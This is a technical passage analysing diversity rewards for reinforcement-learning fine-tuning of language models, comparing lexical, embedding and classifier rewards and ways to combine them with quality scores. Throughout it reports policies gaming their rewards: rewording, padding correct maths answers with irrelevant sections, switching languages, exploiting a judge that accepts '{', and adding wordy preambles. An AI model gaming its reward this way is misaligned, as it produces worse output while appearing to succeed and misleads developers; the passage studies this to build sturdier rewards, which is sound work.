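Noise, padding and topic drift usually make a response worse or longer, so a check on the whole text can penalize them. Rewording a response makes it neither worse nor longer. "Heading to the pool" and "I will go swimming" are equally good answers, so a quality reward should score them the same. A policy can therefore earn a reward for varied wording by restating the same plan, without losing any quality reward.

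### Why rewording pays

Li and colleagues designed DARLING to reward differences in meaning, but also tested a lexical reward for comparison. This reward is the share of a response's four-word sequences that appear in no other response in the group. The table shows what the third response in a group of three would earn if the other two were both "I will go swimming". Because the example sentences are so short, we added a version that uses two-word sequences.

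| Third response | Two-word sequences | Four-word sequences | Classifier that ignores rewording and stray words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I will go swimming" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I will go swimming florp" | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| "Heading to the pool" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| "I will stay home" | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With two-word sequences, the paraphrase gets a higher reward than the new plan, which loses a third of its reward for repeating "I will". With four-word sequences, the two get the same reward, so the effect of training depends on which one the policy samples more often. If a policy has collapsed onto the swimming plan, 1,000 samples might include 40 rewordings of it and 10 other plans, and training would then reinforce rewording four times as often as new plans. The KL penalty does little to prevent this, because ordinary paraphrases of a likely answer are seldom very unlikely.

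Rewording also changes embeddings, though less. With the cosines assumed earlier, set P has a Vendi score of 1.6, compared with 1.0 for set R. Paraphrasing therefore still raises an embedding-based reward somewhat, unless the encoder gives all paraphrases the same vector.

Some training methods rely on the fact that paraphrase raises diversity scores. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trains a model to reword questions. A judge checks that each new version keeps the original meaning, and versions that fail get no reward. Those that pass earn a diversity reward computed from self-BLEU and the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Since the judge has accepted every rewarded version as having the same meaning, differences between their embeddings can come only from phrasing or from changes in meaning that the judge missed. Raising the score by rewording isn't gaming here, because the developers wanted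 paraphrases.

*Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) similarly uses embedding distance to reward varied rewrites of the same training example. It describes the reward as encouraging new semantic content, but new phrasing alone could earn part of it.

### When meanings and wording move in opposite directions

The main results from Li and colleagues show how far a lexical metric can diverge from a count of meanings. They trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real conversations and compared several kinds of reward. DivPO trains on pairs of responses, preferring the most varied of the good ones to the least varied. The rare-response bonus raises the reward for responses that the policy was unlikely to write. They measured quality as the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4-turbo, judged by GPT-4o. The number of meanings is the number of equivalence classes in ten responses, and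 distinct-4 is the share of four-word sequences that are different.

| Model and training | Win rate | Meanings | Distinct-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, no further training | 31.9% | 5.28 | 93.9% |
| 8B, quality only | 48.7% | 2.08 | 92.8% |
| 8B, DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 | 94.1% |
| 8B, rare-response bonus | 45.6% | 3.53 | 93.2% |
| 8B, DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, no further training | 44.6% | 2.95 | 91.7% |
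| 70B, quality only | 73.3% | 2.31 | 94.6% |
| 70B, rare-response bonus | 69.5% | 3.15 | 95.2% |
| 70B, DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 | 95.3% |

When the 70B model trained on quality alone, the number of meanings fell from 2.95 to 2.31 while distinct-4 rose from 91.7% to 94.6%. Someone who reported only distinct-4 would conclude that training had made the model more diverse. Neither metric was part of the reward, so gaming does not explain the disagreement between them.

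Distinct-4 scores are also close for methods that differ considerably in how many distinct meanings they produce. On the 70B model, the rare-response bonus and DARLING differ by 0.1 points on distinct-4, but DARLING produces about one more distinct meaning per ten responses. All the distinct-4 scores fall in a narrow range, from 91.7% to 96.0%.

The paper describes distinct-4 as an average normalized by length but doesn't make clear whether the metric pools the ten responses. If it scores each response separately, ten copies of one fluent answer would score very well.

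### Rewarding new wording

To test a reward for varied wording, Li and colleagues trained one version of the 8B model with quality multiplied by the share of unique four-word sequences as the reward, and another with quality multiplied by the classifier's score. They ran each version with and without the last step of GRPO's advantage formula, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. DARLING leaves that step out because dividing this way magnifies small, noisy differences in reward.

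| Reward | Meanings, with division | Meanings, without | Distinct-4, with division | Distinct-4, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality only | 2.08 | 2.28 | 92.84% | 94.05% |
| Quality × unique four-word sequences | 2.79 | 3.59 | 93.87% | 95.63% |
| Quality × classifier | 3.35 | 5.49 | 94.93% | 96.04% |

The lexical reward added some meanings, probably because new content usually brings new words. Without the division, it raised the count of meanings from 2.28 to 3.59, or 41% of the gain from the classifier reward. On distinct-4, it achieved 79% of the classifier's gain. We would expect this gap if much of the new wording were paraphrase, but the paper doesn't show responses from this run that would confirm it.

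The classifier reward also did better on distinct-4, even though that metric is closer to the lexical reward. A developer who wants variety in both wording and content may therefore lose nothing by rewarding only content.

Quality scores couldn't have revealed the difference between the two models. In unadjusted comparisons with GPT-4-turbo, the model trained on four-word sequences won 66.5% of the time and DARLING won 65.3%. On creative writing prompts, their win rates were 71.9% and 68.8%, with overlapping margins of error.

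The division step had about as much effect as the choice of reward. The classifier reward with the division gave 3.35 meanings, fewer than the lexical reward gave without it. Comparing two diversity rewards therefore requires normalizing both in the same way.

Few other papers compare lexical and semantic rewards on the same model. *Hallucination-R1* combines n-gram overlap and embeddings in one score, so their effects can't be separated. *Creative Priming* (2026) describes a baseline that multiplies quality by diversity and can take the diversity score from embeddings or from a model that groups responses, but it has no lexical option. The conclusion that a lexical reward produces less variety in content therefore rests mainly on the one paper discussed above.

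### The same reward on mathematics problems

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on competition mathematics. The quality reward was 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 otherwise. The table gives averages over four competition benchmarks. Pass@1 is the accuracy of a single response, and pass@128 is the chance that at least one of 128 responses is correct.

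| Reward | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 14.3% | 50.2% |
| Correctness only | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| Correctness × unique four-word sequences | 22.5% | 54.5% |
| Correctness × classifier | 26.9% | 61.0% |

The lexical reward slightly lowered the accuracy of single responses and raised pass@128 by one point, with gains on two benchmarks and losses on the other two. Three of the four benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so a one-point gain could be due to chance.

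Li and colleagues read the responses and found that the policy often exploited the lexical reward by switching to another language or adding reflections on the problem. In one response, it gave the final answer, 8, and then added sections on which parts had been tough, what it had learned, which problems were similar and how hard this one was, none of which helped to solve the problem. The paper doesn't report how often the policy exploited the reward in these ways.

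As with DIVER's reward for unique formulas, such additions raise the score because no other response contains them.

The two scores were multiplied in this setup, so a wrong answer scored zero however unusual its wording. As with DQO on GSM8K, this didn't stop the policy from adding text after a correct answer.

The policy probably padded its answers here because correct solutions to the same problem have to repeat many of the same equations, which makes them harder to reword than a plan for Saturday. On the conversational prompts, a reward model scored the whole response, so useless additions could reduce the quality reward. The easiest exploit therefore depends on what the quality reward does not penalize.

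### How a policy finds a judge's errors

Using a classifier that recognizes paraphrases as the judge removes the reward for rewording, but the policy can then gain reward from the judge's mistakes. This can happen without the policy having any information about the judge, because training samples many responses, some happen to get more reward than they deserve, and the update makes similar responses more common. Wang and colleagues add that this moves a policy toward text that was rare in the judge's training data, where superficial features are more likely to determine the score.

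Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured which errors a policy finds first. They trained a small model on mathematics problems with a language model as the only source of reward. The judge compared each answer with the correct one. Such judges sometimes accept an answer that consists only of "{" or "Thought process:". For each of 14 patterns like these, the researchers measured how often the policy produced it before training and how often the judge wrongly accepted it. They multiplied the two rates to get the pattern's exposure:

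$$\text{exposure} = \text{rate at which the policy produces the pattern} \times \text{rate at which the judge accepts it}$$

The policy learned to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of these runs, and the one the policy produced most often in only 2.

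Before these runs, the researchers trained the original model on examples containing the patterns, because only 19 of its 174,760 responses had contained any. Without this step, the policy exploited none of the judge's weaknesses in 300 training steps. A weakness in the judge can therefore go unexploited if the policy never happens to produce text that triggers it.

By the same logic, we can estimate which errors of a diversity judge matter most by multiplying how often the judge makes each error by how often the policy writes the kind of text that triggers it. Suppose a judge counts a nonsense word as a new meaning 90% of the time, and counts a new reason for the same plan as a new meaning 40% of the time. If the policy writes a nonsense word in one of every 10,000 responses and gives a reason in 30% of them, the products are 0.00009 and 0.12. The policy would be rewarded for new reasons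 more than a thousand times as often as for nonsense words, even though the judge is more likely to misjudge a nonsense word when it sees one.

A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to this risk. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge that was 97.9% accurate with one that was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one. This happened because the more accurate judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the less accurate judge.

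A policy can exploit a diversity judge that labels equivalent answers as different, because it earns a reward without adding diversity. It can't exploit the opposite error, which withholds a reward for answers that do differ. The accuracy figures for the classifiers behind *NoveltyBench* and DARLING don't separate the two kinds of error.

Exploitation also depended on problem difficulty. It occurred in 12 of the 21 runs that used hard problems and examples of the patterns, and never on easy problems. A wrongly accepted answer to a hard problem is often the only one rewarded in its group, so the update reinforces it strongly. In a group of eight responses, a single rewarded response has an advantage of 2.47, but if six are rewarded, each has an advantage of only 0.54.

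A judge's errors affect a diversity reward most on prompts where the policy has collapsed, which are the prompts that need more variety. Suppose seven of eight responses are "I will go swimming." The eighth gives the same plan with a reason added, and the judge mistakes it for a new plan. Under DARLING's diversity score, the eighth response is 0.75 above the group average. If the group instead contains four plans, each given twice, the same mistake puts a response only 0.11 above the average.

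Blocking one exploit may only lead the policy to another. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected one of the patterns, and the policy exploited a different pattern each time.

### Openings in a diversity judge

A diversity judge has weaknesses that a judge of correctness doesn't have, because it must decide which differences count. Four kinds of change are cheap for a policy and may pass for new content:

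- Invented names: "I will go swimming with Ana" and "I will go swimming with Ben".
- Changed formatting: one response is a sentence, and another gives the same plan as a heading with a list under it.
- New reasons: "I will go swimming because it's hot" and "I will go swimming to get some exercise".
- Near-equivalents: "I will go swimming at ten" and "I will go swimming at eleven".

A judge that gives a yes-or-no verdict rewards small differences as much as large ones. If it counts swimming at ten and swimming at eleven as different, that pair scores as high as swimming and staying home. The policy then has no incentive to go beyond the smallest difference the judge accepts. An embedding distance at least gives higher scores to larger differences, though they may be differences of subject.

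These errors can also remove the incentive to find anything new. If all four responses in a group say "I will go swimming" but give different reasons, and the judge counts each as a new meaning, every response has a diversity score of 1. Replacing one of them with "I will stay home" would not raise the score.

No published study seems to document a policy that learned to exploit a diversity judge's errors. *Forty Shades of Blue* predicts that a policy could exploit a reward for diversity alone by producing "superficially different responses", among other ways. The closest observed case is DivLM, the story-writing method described earlier, in which the policy filled its stories with more and more names until the researchers capped the number that counted. That policy exploited the scoring formula, though, and the judge may have listed the names correctly.

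The responses that Li and colleagues published from DARLING suggest that new explanations can raise a diversity score even when the answer repeats. Besides repeating a shop and a number with new explanations, as described earlier, the trained 70B model chose a quokka in two of four responses when asked for a random animal, and gave different facts about quokkas each time. A diversity judge doesn't check whether a new explanation is true, and in three of its four responses to the request for a number, the model said it had used a cryptographically strong random number generator, which a model that only writes text would not have done.

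We can check these examples without a judge by counting different answers and ignoring the explanations. In four responses to each prompt, the trained model named three shops, three numbers and three animals, while the original model named one of each. Most of the gain in these examples is therefore real, since counting a repeated answer with a new reason as different would raise the trained model's count from three to at most four. But the researchers chose the examples, and the quality reward may have encouraged the explanations even without a diversity reward.

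The published scores are not enough to determine how much of DARLING's overall gain comes from the judge's errors, because the reward classifier and the classifier used for the test scores were trained on the same human labels. If both mistake a new reason for a new answer, the policy gets credit for new reasons in both training and testing. A panel of independent judges would be less likely to share the error. The mathematics results are better evidence because pass@128 was measured with a checker that compares final answers.

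The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that optimizers can't exploit the errors of diversity judges. Few researchers have trained against such a judge, and those who test the results with a similar one could easily miss the problem.

### A judge that gives broken stories higher diversity scores

The method in *Avoidance Decoding for Diverse Multi-Branch Story Generation* (Park, Yang and Jung, 2025) illustrates what a diversity judge might reward. It requires no training. When the model picks each token, the method subtracts a penalty from the scores of candidates that would make the story resemble earlier stories for the same prompt. One part of the penalty compares the model's internal representations of single tokens, and the other compares embeddings of the whole text.

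OpenAI's model o4-mini read 15 stories per prompt and rated how diverse they were. It also rated each story for degeneration, meaning broken grammar, incoherence, odd word choice and noise, from 0 to 1. Park and colleagues treat an average above 0.1 as unacceptable. They tried five combinations of the penalty's strength and the minimum weight on its token-level part:

| Strength | Minimum token-level weight | Degeneration | Diversity score (out of 100) |
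| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.006 | 39.50 |
| 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.028 | 47.25 |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.090 | 54.25 |
| 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.120 | 61.04 |
| 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 67.95 |

The diversity score rose with degeneration at every step, and the two settings above the limit scored highest. Stronger penalties may have made the stories both more varied and worse, in which case the judge rated both correctly. Alternatively, the judge may have wrongly rated broken text as diverse.

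Ratings by seven people suggest that the judge was at least too generous. They rated stories from 1 to 5, and higher is better in both human columns below. The judge's scores are for stories that Mistral 7B wrote from one of the two prompt collections.

| Method | Judge: diversity | People: diversity | People: intact language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary top-k sampling | 22.60 | 3.38 | 3.94 |
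| Token-level penalty only | 69.75 | 3.33 | 2.24 |
| Both penalties | 65.40 | 3.48 | 3.06 |

The judge scored the full method almost three times as high as top-k sampling, while people saw hardly any difference. The version with only the token-level penalty got the highest score from the judge and the lowest of the three from people. With only 21 ratings per method, the differences between the human diversity ratings could easily be due to chance, and poor language may have lowered some of the ratings. Over all the methods tested, the judge's score correlated with human ratings at 0.51. BLEU overlap had a stronger correlation of −0.73, which is negative because people found overlapping stories less diverse.

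Differences in instructions may explain much of the disagreement between the judge and the human raters. The judge's prompt said to "be generous when minor shifts in character, setting, or literary device occur". The human raters had to rate how fundamentally the stories differed, beyond simple changes to names. If developers used this judge as a reward, a policy could score well by reusing the same plot with new names and settings, and the judge would still be following its instructions.

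Nobody optimized a model against the judge, so this isn't gaming. Park and colleagues used the judge's score to choose one setting of their method, but only among settings that kept degeneration at 0.1 or below. Without that limit, choosing the highest score in the first table would have selected the most broken stories.

### Foreign words in stories trained on a fixed rubric

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, observed a model exploiting its judge during training, although the judge rated quality rather than diversity. Their baseline trains Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to write stories, using scores against a fixed rubric as the reward. The reward climbed almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against its untrained version did not consistently improve. Some of the trained model's stories contained non-English tokens, in one case in the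 middle of the opening sentence, though the paper doesn't report how many stories did. The model's score for repeated phrases also rose from 11.5 to 13.6.

Motwani and colleagues' own method changes the target during training. The judge compares pairs of stories on one criterion at a time, and they add another criterion every 100 steps. They chose that interval because, when they trained models on single criteria, the stories kept improving on the trained criterion but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. The full method lowered the repetition score to 7.5, and in 70.5% of comparisons human raters preferred its stories to those of the untrained model.

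Their analysis also shows how a judge can become misleading without changing. Suppose we sample two responses and keep the one that the judge prefers. The expected gain in quality is

$$\text{gain} = \mu\,\nu$$

where $\mu$ is the average difference in quality between two responses and $\nu$ is how far the judge's accuracy exceeds 50%, giving more weight to pairs with a larger difference. Suppose the judge is right about 90% of ordinary pairs but only 10% of pairs in which the worse response contains an exploit, and all differences in quality are equal. If a share $s$ of pairs contains the exploit, then $\nu = 0.4 - 0.8s$. As training makes the exploit more common, $\nu$ falls, and once $s$ exceeds one half the judge's preferences make the responses worse.

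The same arithmetic applies to a judge that ranks response sets by diversity. The stray tokens are weaker evidence, because a judge that overlooks them when rating a story might also overlook them when comparing two stories. They matter more for rewards that multiply diversity by quality, as DARLING's does, because there the quality score has to stop the policy from adding noise. If the quality judge overlooks a foreign word and the diversity judge counts it as a difference, the word raises the reward without lowering the quality score.

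## Building a diversity reward that is harder to game

The way a developer combines the diversity score with the quality score partly determines how much a policy gains from a stray foreign word or an extra paragraph. Developers can also cap the diversity reward, give it only to good responses, or penalize particular tricks. Each safeguard still leaves some way to game the reward, and most also discourage some variety that users would want.

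### Sums, products and gates

Let $q$ be a response's quality and $d$ its diversity. The three common rules are

$$r_{\text{sum}} = q + w\,d, \qquad r_{\text{product}} = q\,d, \qquad r_{\text{gate}} = \begin{cases} q + w\,d & \text{if } q \ge \tau\\ q & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $w$ is the weight on diversity and $\tau$ is a quality threshold. DARLING uses a product, while DivLM and MoDA use gates. The table applies each rule to invented scores, with $w = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$.

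| Response | Quality | Diversity | Sum | Product | Gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: good, fairly ordinary | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.18 | 1.1 |
| B: poor, unusual | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.27 | 0.3 |
| Correct answer | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| Correct answer with padding, quality from the final answer only | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.60 | 1.6 |
| Correct answer with padding, quality from the whole text | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.4 |

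The sum and the product both rank B above A. The gate ranks A above B, because B falls below the threshold and gets no credit for being unusual.

None of the rules discourages padding if the quality score depends only on the final answer. If quality depends on the whole text and padding lowers it to 0.4, the sum and the gate give the plain answer a higher reward. The product still gives the padded answer a higher reward, because tripling the diversity outweighs losing more than half the quality.

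The weight in a sum is hard to choose. *Forty Shades of Blue* compared sums at three weights with MoDA's gate, which also uses a weight of 100. The table shows average accuracy on seven general tests, with and without a role in the prompt, and the embedding distance between responses to open-ended requests.

| Reward | Accuracy without a role | Accuracy with a role | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
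| Quality only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Sum, weight 1 | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Sum, weight 10 | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Sum, weight 100 | 61.6% | 5.4% | 0.970 |
| Diversity only | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Gate, weight 100 | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 |

At a weight of 10, the sum produced distances typical of unrelated texts, and accuracy with a role fell even lower than under the diversity reward alone. The gated reward kept its accuracy at ten times that weight. In the main results, MoDA has the same accuracy without a role but a distance of 0.482, after twice as much training, so the last row may combine figures from two runs. But that wouldn't explain why the two heavily weighted sums collapsed.

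A sum works much better when both scores have the same scale. Li and colleagues standardized quality and diversity (subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation) before adding them. On the 8B Llama model, the standardized sum gave 5.23 different meanings in ten responses and a length-adjusted win rate of 53.2%, compared with 5.49 and 55.2% for DARLING's product. On creative writing, the sum scored 69.2% and the product 68.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. They chose the product mainly because it doesn't require choosing a weight or matching scales.

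However, a product depends on where the quality scale has its zero. If we subtract 0.2 from the quality of both A and B, A has the higher product, 0.14 to 0.09. Many reward models learn from comparisons between responses, so only the differences between their scores are meaningful, and zero is arbitrary. Negative scores are a worse problem, because they make the product higher for more repetitive responses. A response with a quality of −2 gets −0.4 if its diversity is 0.2 and −1.8 if its diversity is 0.9. And if every response in a group has a diversity of zero, as in set R, every product is zero and the policy learns nothing from differences in quality.

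*Forty Shades of Blue* reports a test in which multiplying quality by diversity also failed to protect quality. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with DARLING on their own mixture of prompts. When the model was asked to propose a new scientific paper, the distance between responses rose from 0.155 to 0.541, but quality fell from 4.25 to 2.33. In a second version, trained on the kind of prompts that DARLING's developers used, quality fell only to 4.03, but distance rose only to 0.192. Because the researchers were testing a competing method, these results are weaker evidence than a neutral party's comparison would be.

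### Where to set the gate

DivLM's quality score is the average of three yes-or-no checks: whether the story follows the prompt, whether it is complete, and whether it is free of comments that aren't part of the story. Critically flawed text, such as a very short or incoherent story, gets −1 instead. A story earns the diversity reward, which is between 0 and 1, only if its quality score is at least 2/3, so a story below that threshold can never outscore one that meets it.

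Above the gate, though, the rule is an ordinary sum, so an incomplete story that passes the other two checks and has a diversity of 0.8 scores 1.47, while a complete story with a diversity of 0.4 scores 1.40. When Solati Dehkordi and Lampos replaced the category reward with embedding distance, only 85.0% of the trained model's stories were complete, compared with 98.5% under the original reward. A threshold of 2/3 can't prevent this because an incomplete story can still pass. A threshold of 1 would prevent it, but Solati Dehkordi and Lampos tried both and got a better combination of quality and diversity with 2/3.

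Reward models tend to score some prompts higher than others, so a single threshold may be too strict for one prompt and too lax for the next. MoDA therefore computes one for each prompt. It scores five responses from the starting model and sets

$$\tau = s_{\min} + \alpha\,(s_{\max} - \bar{s})$$

where $s_{\min}$, $\bar{s}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest, average and highest scores. Suppose the scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and $\alpha = 0.5$. The threshold is then 3.5, well below the average of 5.

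A policy could let its quality slip from 5 to 3.5 and keep the whole diversity reward. MoDA also rewards quality directly, with

$$r_{\text{qual}} = \mu \tanh\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{\gamma(\bar{s}-s_{\min})}\right)$$

leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero. With $\mu = \gamma = 1$, the slip costs the policy 0.46. Its diversity score is half the cosine distance to the nearest other response, with a weight of 100, so lowering that cosine from 0.8 to 0.7 earns 5 points, more than ten times the loss. This may help to explain why quality on *NoveltyBench* fell so far when MoDA's model reasoned before answering, even though the gate was in place.

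A strict gate has the opposite problem, because a policy that can't reach the threshold gets no training for diversity. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos saw this when they trained a model on fiction and then restored its instruction-following ability to varying degrees, by adding back a share $s$ of the difference in weights between the instruction-tuned model and the base model. With $s$ at 0.4 or below, the policy never reached the threshold or couldn't stay above it, so it got no sustained training for diversity. Between 0.5 and 0.9, it crossed the threshold and training worked. At 1, the policy started with the best quality but had too little flexibility left to become more diverse.

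A gate can also suppress good ideas that the policy executes badly. A first attempt at an unfamiliar kind of story is likely to be worse than the hundredth attempt at a familiar one. If that first attempt falls below the threshold, its novelty earns no reward, so training doesn't encourage further attempts that might be better.

Below the threshold, DivLM and MoDA still reward better responses more than worse ones. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* instead gives every response that fails its check a reward of zero. Its policy rewrites worked solutions, which then serve as training data for another model. In an ablation on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 74.96% of rewrites passed the check after training with this hard gate, compared with 71.58% with a softer rule. The final model's average mathematics score was also higher (21.12 compared with 19.52). The hard gate seems to have helped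 here, but the policy was given a correct solution and only had to reword it. On tasks where the policy must find the answer itself, many groups may contain no response that passes.

### Limiting how much diversity can earn

DIVER's developers claim that their potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but as we saw earlier, the usual guarantee doesn't cover their version.

Even a valid theorem about the best possible policy wouldn't say which policy training will reach. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* therefore adds safeguards, in case the policy over-exploits the diversity reward and neglects correctness:

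$$r' = r + \lambda \cdot \min(d, \sigma) \cdot [\text{correct}]$$

where the last factor is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, $\sigma$ is a cap, and the weight $\lambda$ shrinks during training.

The cap limits how much padding can raise the reward. In the earlier example of a response padded with 36 unique formulas, a cap of 0.5 means the last 32 add nothing. But the first four still count in full, and a new method that scores 0.9 gets the same capped reward as a little padding.

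Shrinking the weight may not reduce the incentive to pad, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose four of eight responses are correct, and one of those four has a diversity of 0.5 while the other three have 0.1. The advantage of the more diverse response exceeds that of the other correct ones by 0.65 with $\lambda = 1$, but by only 0.08 with $\lambda = 0.1$. If all eight are correct and the other seven have a diversity of 0.1, the gap is 3.02 at either weight, because the division cancels the weight, as it did in the GSM8K padding example. On easy problems, the incentive to pad therefore stays at full strength until $\lambda$ reaches zero. A developer who relies on a shrinking weight should leave out the division, as DARLING does.

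Rewarding diversity only in correct responses prevented the runaway growth of wrong answers described earlier. However, a wrong answer with a promising new approach receives no reward, and a group of eight wrong answers provides no signal. The complete method still seems to have explored more widely than competing methods. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, it solved 50.0% of the 30 problems in at least one of 32 attempts, two problems (6.7 percentage points) more than a method that encourages randomness token by token. Across six mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy was between 42.3% and 43.1% for the three versions of DIVER, compared with 40.7% for a variant of GRPO without the diversity reward.

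The researchers also tried measuring diversity on only the first 200, 500 or 1,000 tokens of each response. This would remove the reward for padding near the end of a long response, but accuracy was worse than when they measured the full response. It may be better to stop measuring at the first final answer. That would keep the whole solution and exclude a second problem like the one DQO's policy added, but the policy could then put its padding before the answer.

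DivLM limits a different quantity, the number of names that count. The capped version of its formula is

$$R_{\text{ne}} = \left(1 - \frac{\min\!\big(\sum_{\nu\in Q}\frac{g(\nu)-1}{G-1},\,u\big)}{\min(|Q|,\,u)}\right)^{h}$$

where $u$ is the average number of names in the original model's stories. With $u = 4$, the earlier example of a story with four names, one of them in every story of the group, stays at 0.24 when the policy adds four unique names. Removing all the names doesn't help either, because a story without names gets the average score of the stories that have them.

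The cap penalizes large casts even when a story needs them. A story with eight names, two of which appear in every story of the group, repeats the same share of its names as the four-name story but scores only $0.5^5 = 0.03$. This may be why the trained model used slightly fewer different names than the original.

### Crediting each response among the valid ones

A gate decides who gets the diversity reward, but bad responses can still distort the scores of good ones if they take part in the comparison. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* avoids this by discarding invalid responses first. It then credits each remaining response with its marginal contribution, the amount by which the set's diversity falls when that response is removed:

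$$\Delta_k = D(S) - D(S \setminus \{k\}), \qquad r_{\text{div}} = \max(0,\ \Delta_k)$$

$D$ is the average of $(1-\cos)/2$ over all pairs of valid responses. DQO credits responses by removal too, but with a determinant.

Suppose a group contains "I will go swimming" twice, "I will stay home" once, and a fact about volcanoes that fails the quality check. We again assume a cosine of 0.5 between the two plans and 0 between the volcano fact and everything else.

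| Response | Contribution with all four compared | Contribution among valid responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I will go swimming" (each copy) | 0 | 0 |
| "I will stay home" | 0 | 0.17 |
| Fact about volcanoes | 0.17, which the gate withholds | not counted |

When the comparison includes the volcano fact, the set is just as diverse without the new plan, so the plan gets no credit and no response in the group would earn a diversity reward. Leaving the volcano fact out gives the new plan the credit.

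This reward has a bias of its own. With $m$ valid responses, the contribution equals

$$\Delta_k = \frac{2}{m}\left(\bar{d}_k - D(S \setminus \{k\})\right)$$

where $\bar{d}_k$ is the average distance from response $k$ to the others. A response earns something only if it lies farther from the others than they lie from one another. Suppose three different plans have cosines of 0.5 with each other, and a fourth, rambling answer that just passes the check has a cosine of 0.2 with each of them. The rambling answer earns 0.075 and the three plans earn nothing. Drifting as far as the check allows is then the only way to get the reward.

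MoDA rewards each response for its distance to the nearest other response, which spreads the credit more evenly. With MoDA's halved cosine distance, the same four responses earn 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.4, and any response with an exact copy earns zero. But MoDA also compares a response with those that failed the gate. If one role writes "I will stay home" and another writes a garbled version of the same sentence, the good response loses most of its credit because it resembles the bad one. Computing the nearest neighbour among only the passing responses would fix this.

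When the researchers removed the diversity reward from the rewriting method entirely, the final model's average score on mathematics fell from 21.12 to 20.18. So the reward helped somewhat, but the published ablation didn't test the marginal formula separately, and a simpler reward might have worked as well. A marginal reward also needs at least two valid responses. The method sets it to zero when there are fewer, which will happen most often on the hardest prompts.

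### Penalties for particular tricks

MoDA subtracts points for excessive length, answering in the wrong language, and formatting errors, including any mention of the role label. The role-label penalty matters because the policy writes each response under a different role, and opening each one with its label, such as "As role 3", would give every response a word that the others lacked.

A penalty works only if it is larger than the gain from the trick. The language penalty for the Qwen and Llama models has a weight of 0.1. If it is a flat deduction, an increase of 0.001 in the distance to the nearest response offsets it, because distance has a weight of 100. The quality gate probably did much to prevent language mixing in those models. For GLM-4-9B, the researchers saw severe language mixing and raised the penalty's weight to 100 according to the text, or to 10 according to the table of settings.

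The length penalty starts at 512 tokens. If each further token lowers the reward by 0.01, then 100 extra tokens lower it by one point, which an increase of 0.01 in distance offsets. Padding below 512 tokens carries no penalty, and a solution to a school mathematics problem would probably fit within that limit along with a second, unrelated problem.

These rules also forbid some legitimate variety. A user who asks for greetings from around the world wants several languages, and a length limit that suits a factual question is too short for a story. *Forty Shades of Blue* acknowledges that a uniform length penalty works poorly across prompts of different complexity and suggests adapting the penalty to the prompt.

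Deleting the offending text before scoring is sometimes simpler. In one version of MoDA, each role was told to begin its response with the name of a particular fruit, such as "APPLE" or "BANANA". The researchers removed the fruit names before computing quality and diversity, so they could not raise the score. They also excluded the model's hidden reasoning. Deletion needs no weight, but it works only for text that a program can recognize reliably.

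### The KL penalty and the starting model

MoDA gives the KL penalty a weight of 0.01, and DIVER leaves the penalty out. MoDA also gives diversity a weight of 100, so by the arithmetic in the first section, a gain of 0.0014 in distance would offset the KL penalty for a response being a million times less likely. This figure is rough because GRPO rescales the rewards, but a penalty this weak is unlikely to restrain the policy for long.

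Raising the penalty only partly solves the problem. The penalty depends only on how likely a response was, so it penalizes a rare but excellent plan for Saturday as much as equally rare nonsense. It also keeps the policy close to a starting model that may already have collapsed onto a few answers.

*Patch the Distribution Mismatch* builds a similar restraint into the reward. It computes the average log-probability per token that the original model gives to each valid rewrite, compares it with those of the other valid rewrites in the group, and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. An average rewrite scores 0.5, and one whose log-probability is a standard deviation higher scores about 0.73. Removing this term lowered the final model's average on general benchmarks from 43.17 to 39.37. Because only valid rewrites are compared, the term can't reward a wrong answer. But since it averages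 over tokens, predictable filler can raise the score. If 20 tokens average −1.0 and the policy adds 20 tokens of stock phrases averaging −0.2, the average rises to −0.6.

### When the quality score is wrong

A policy that can inflate its quality score can pass any gate based on that score. GLM-4-9B did this after MoDA training by adding needless preambles such as "As a model..." to its answers. The reward model gave higher scores to wordy responses even when the prompt called for a short answer, and a preamble is far too short to trigger a length penalty that starts at 512 tokens.

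On *NoveltyBench*, the distance between GLM-4-9B's responses rose from 0.408 to 0.521, but their quality fell from 4.14 to 2.739. Removing the preambles raised quality to 3.302, so the preambles account for about 40% of the loss. During training, the gate would have let many of these responses through, because the biased reward model was scoring them.

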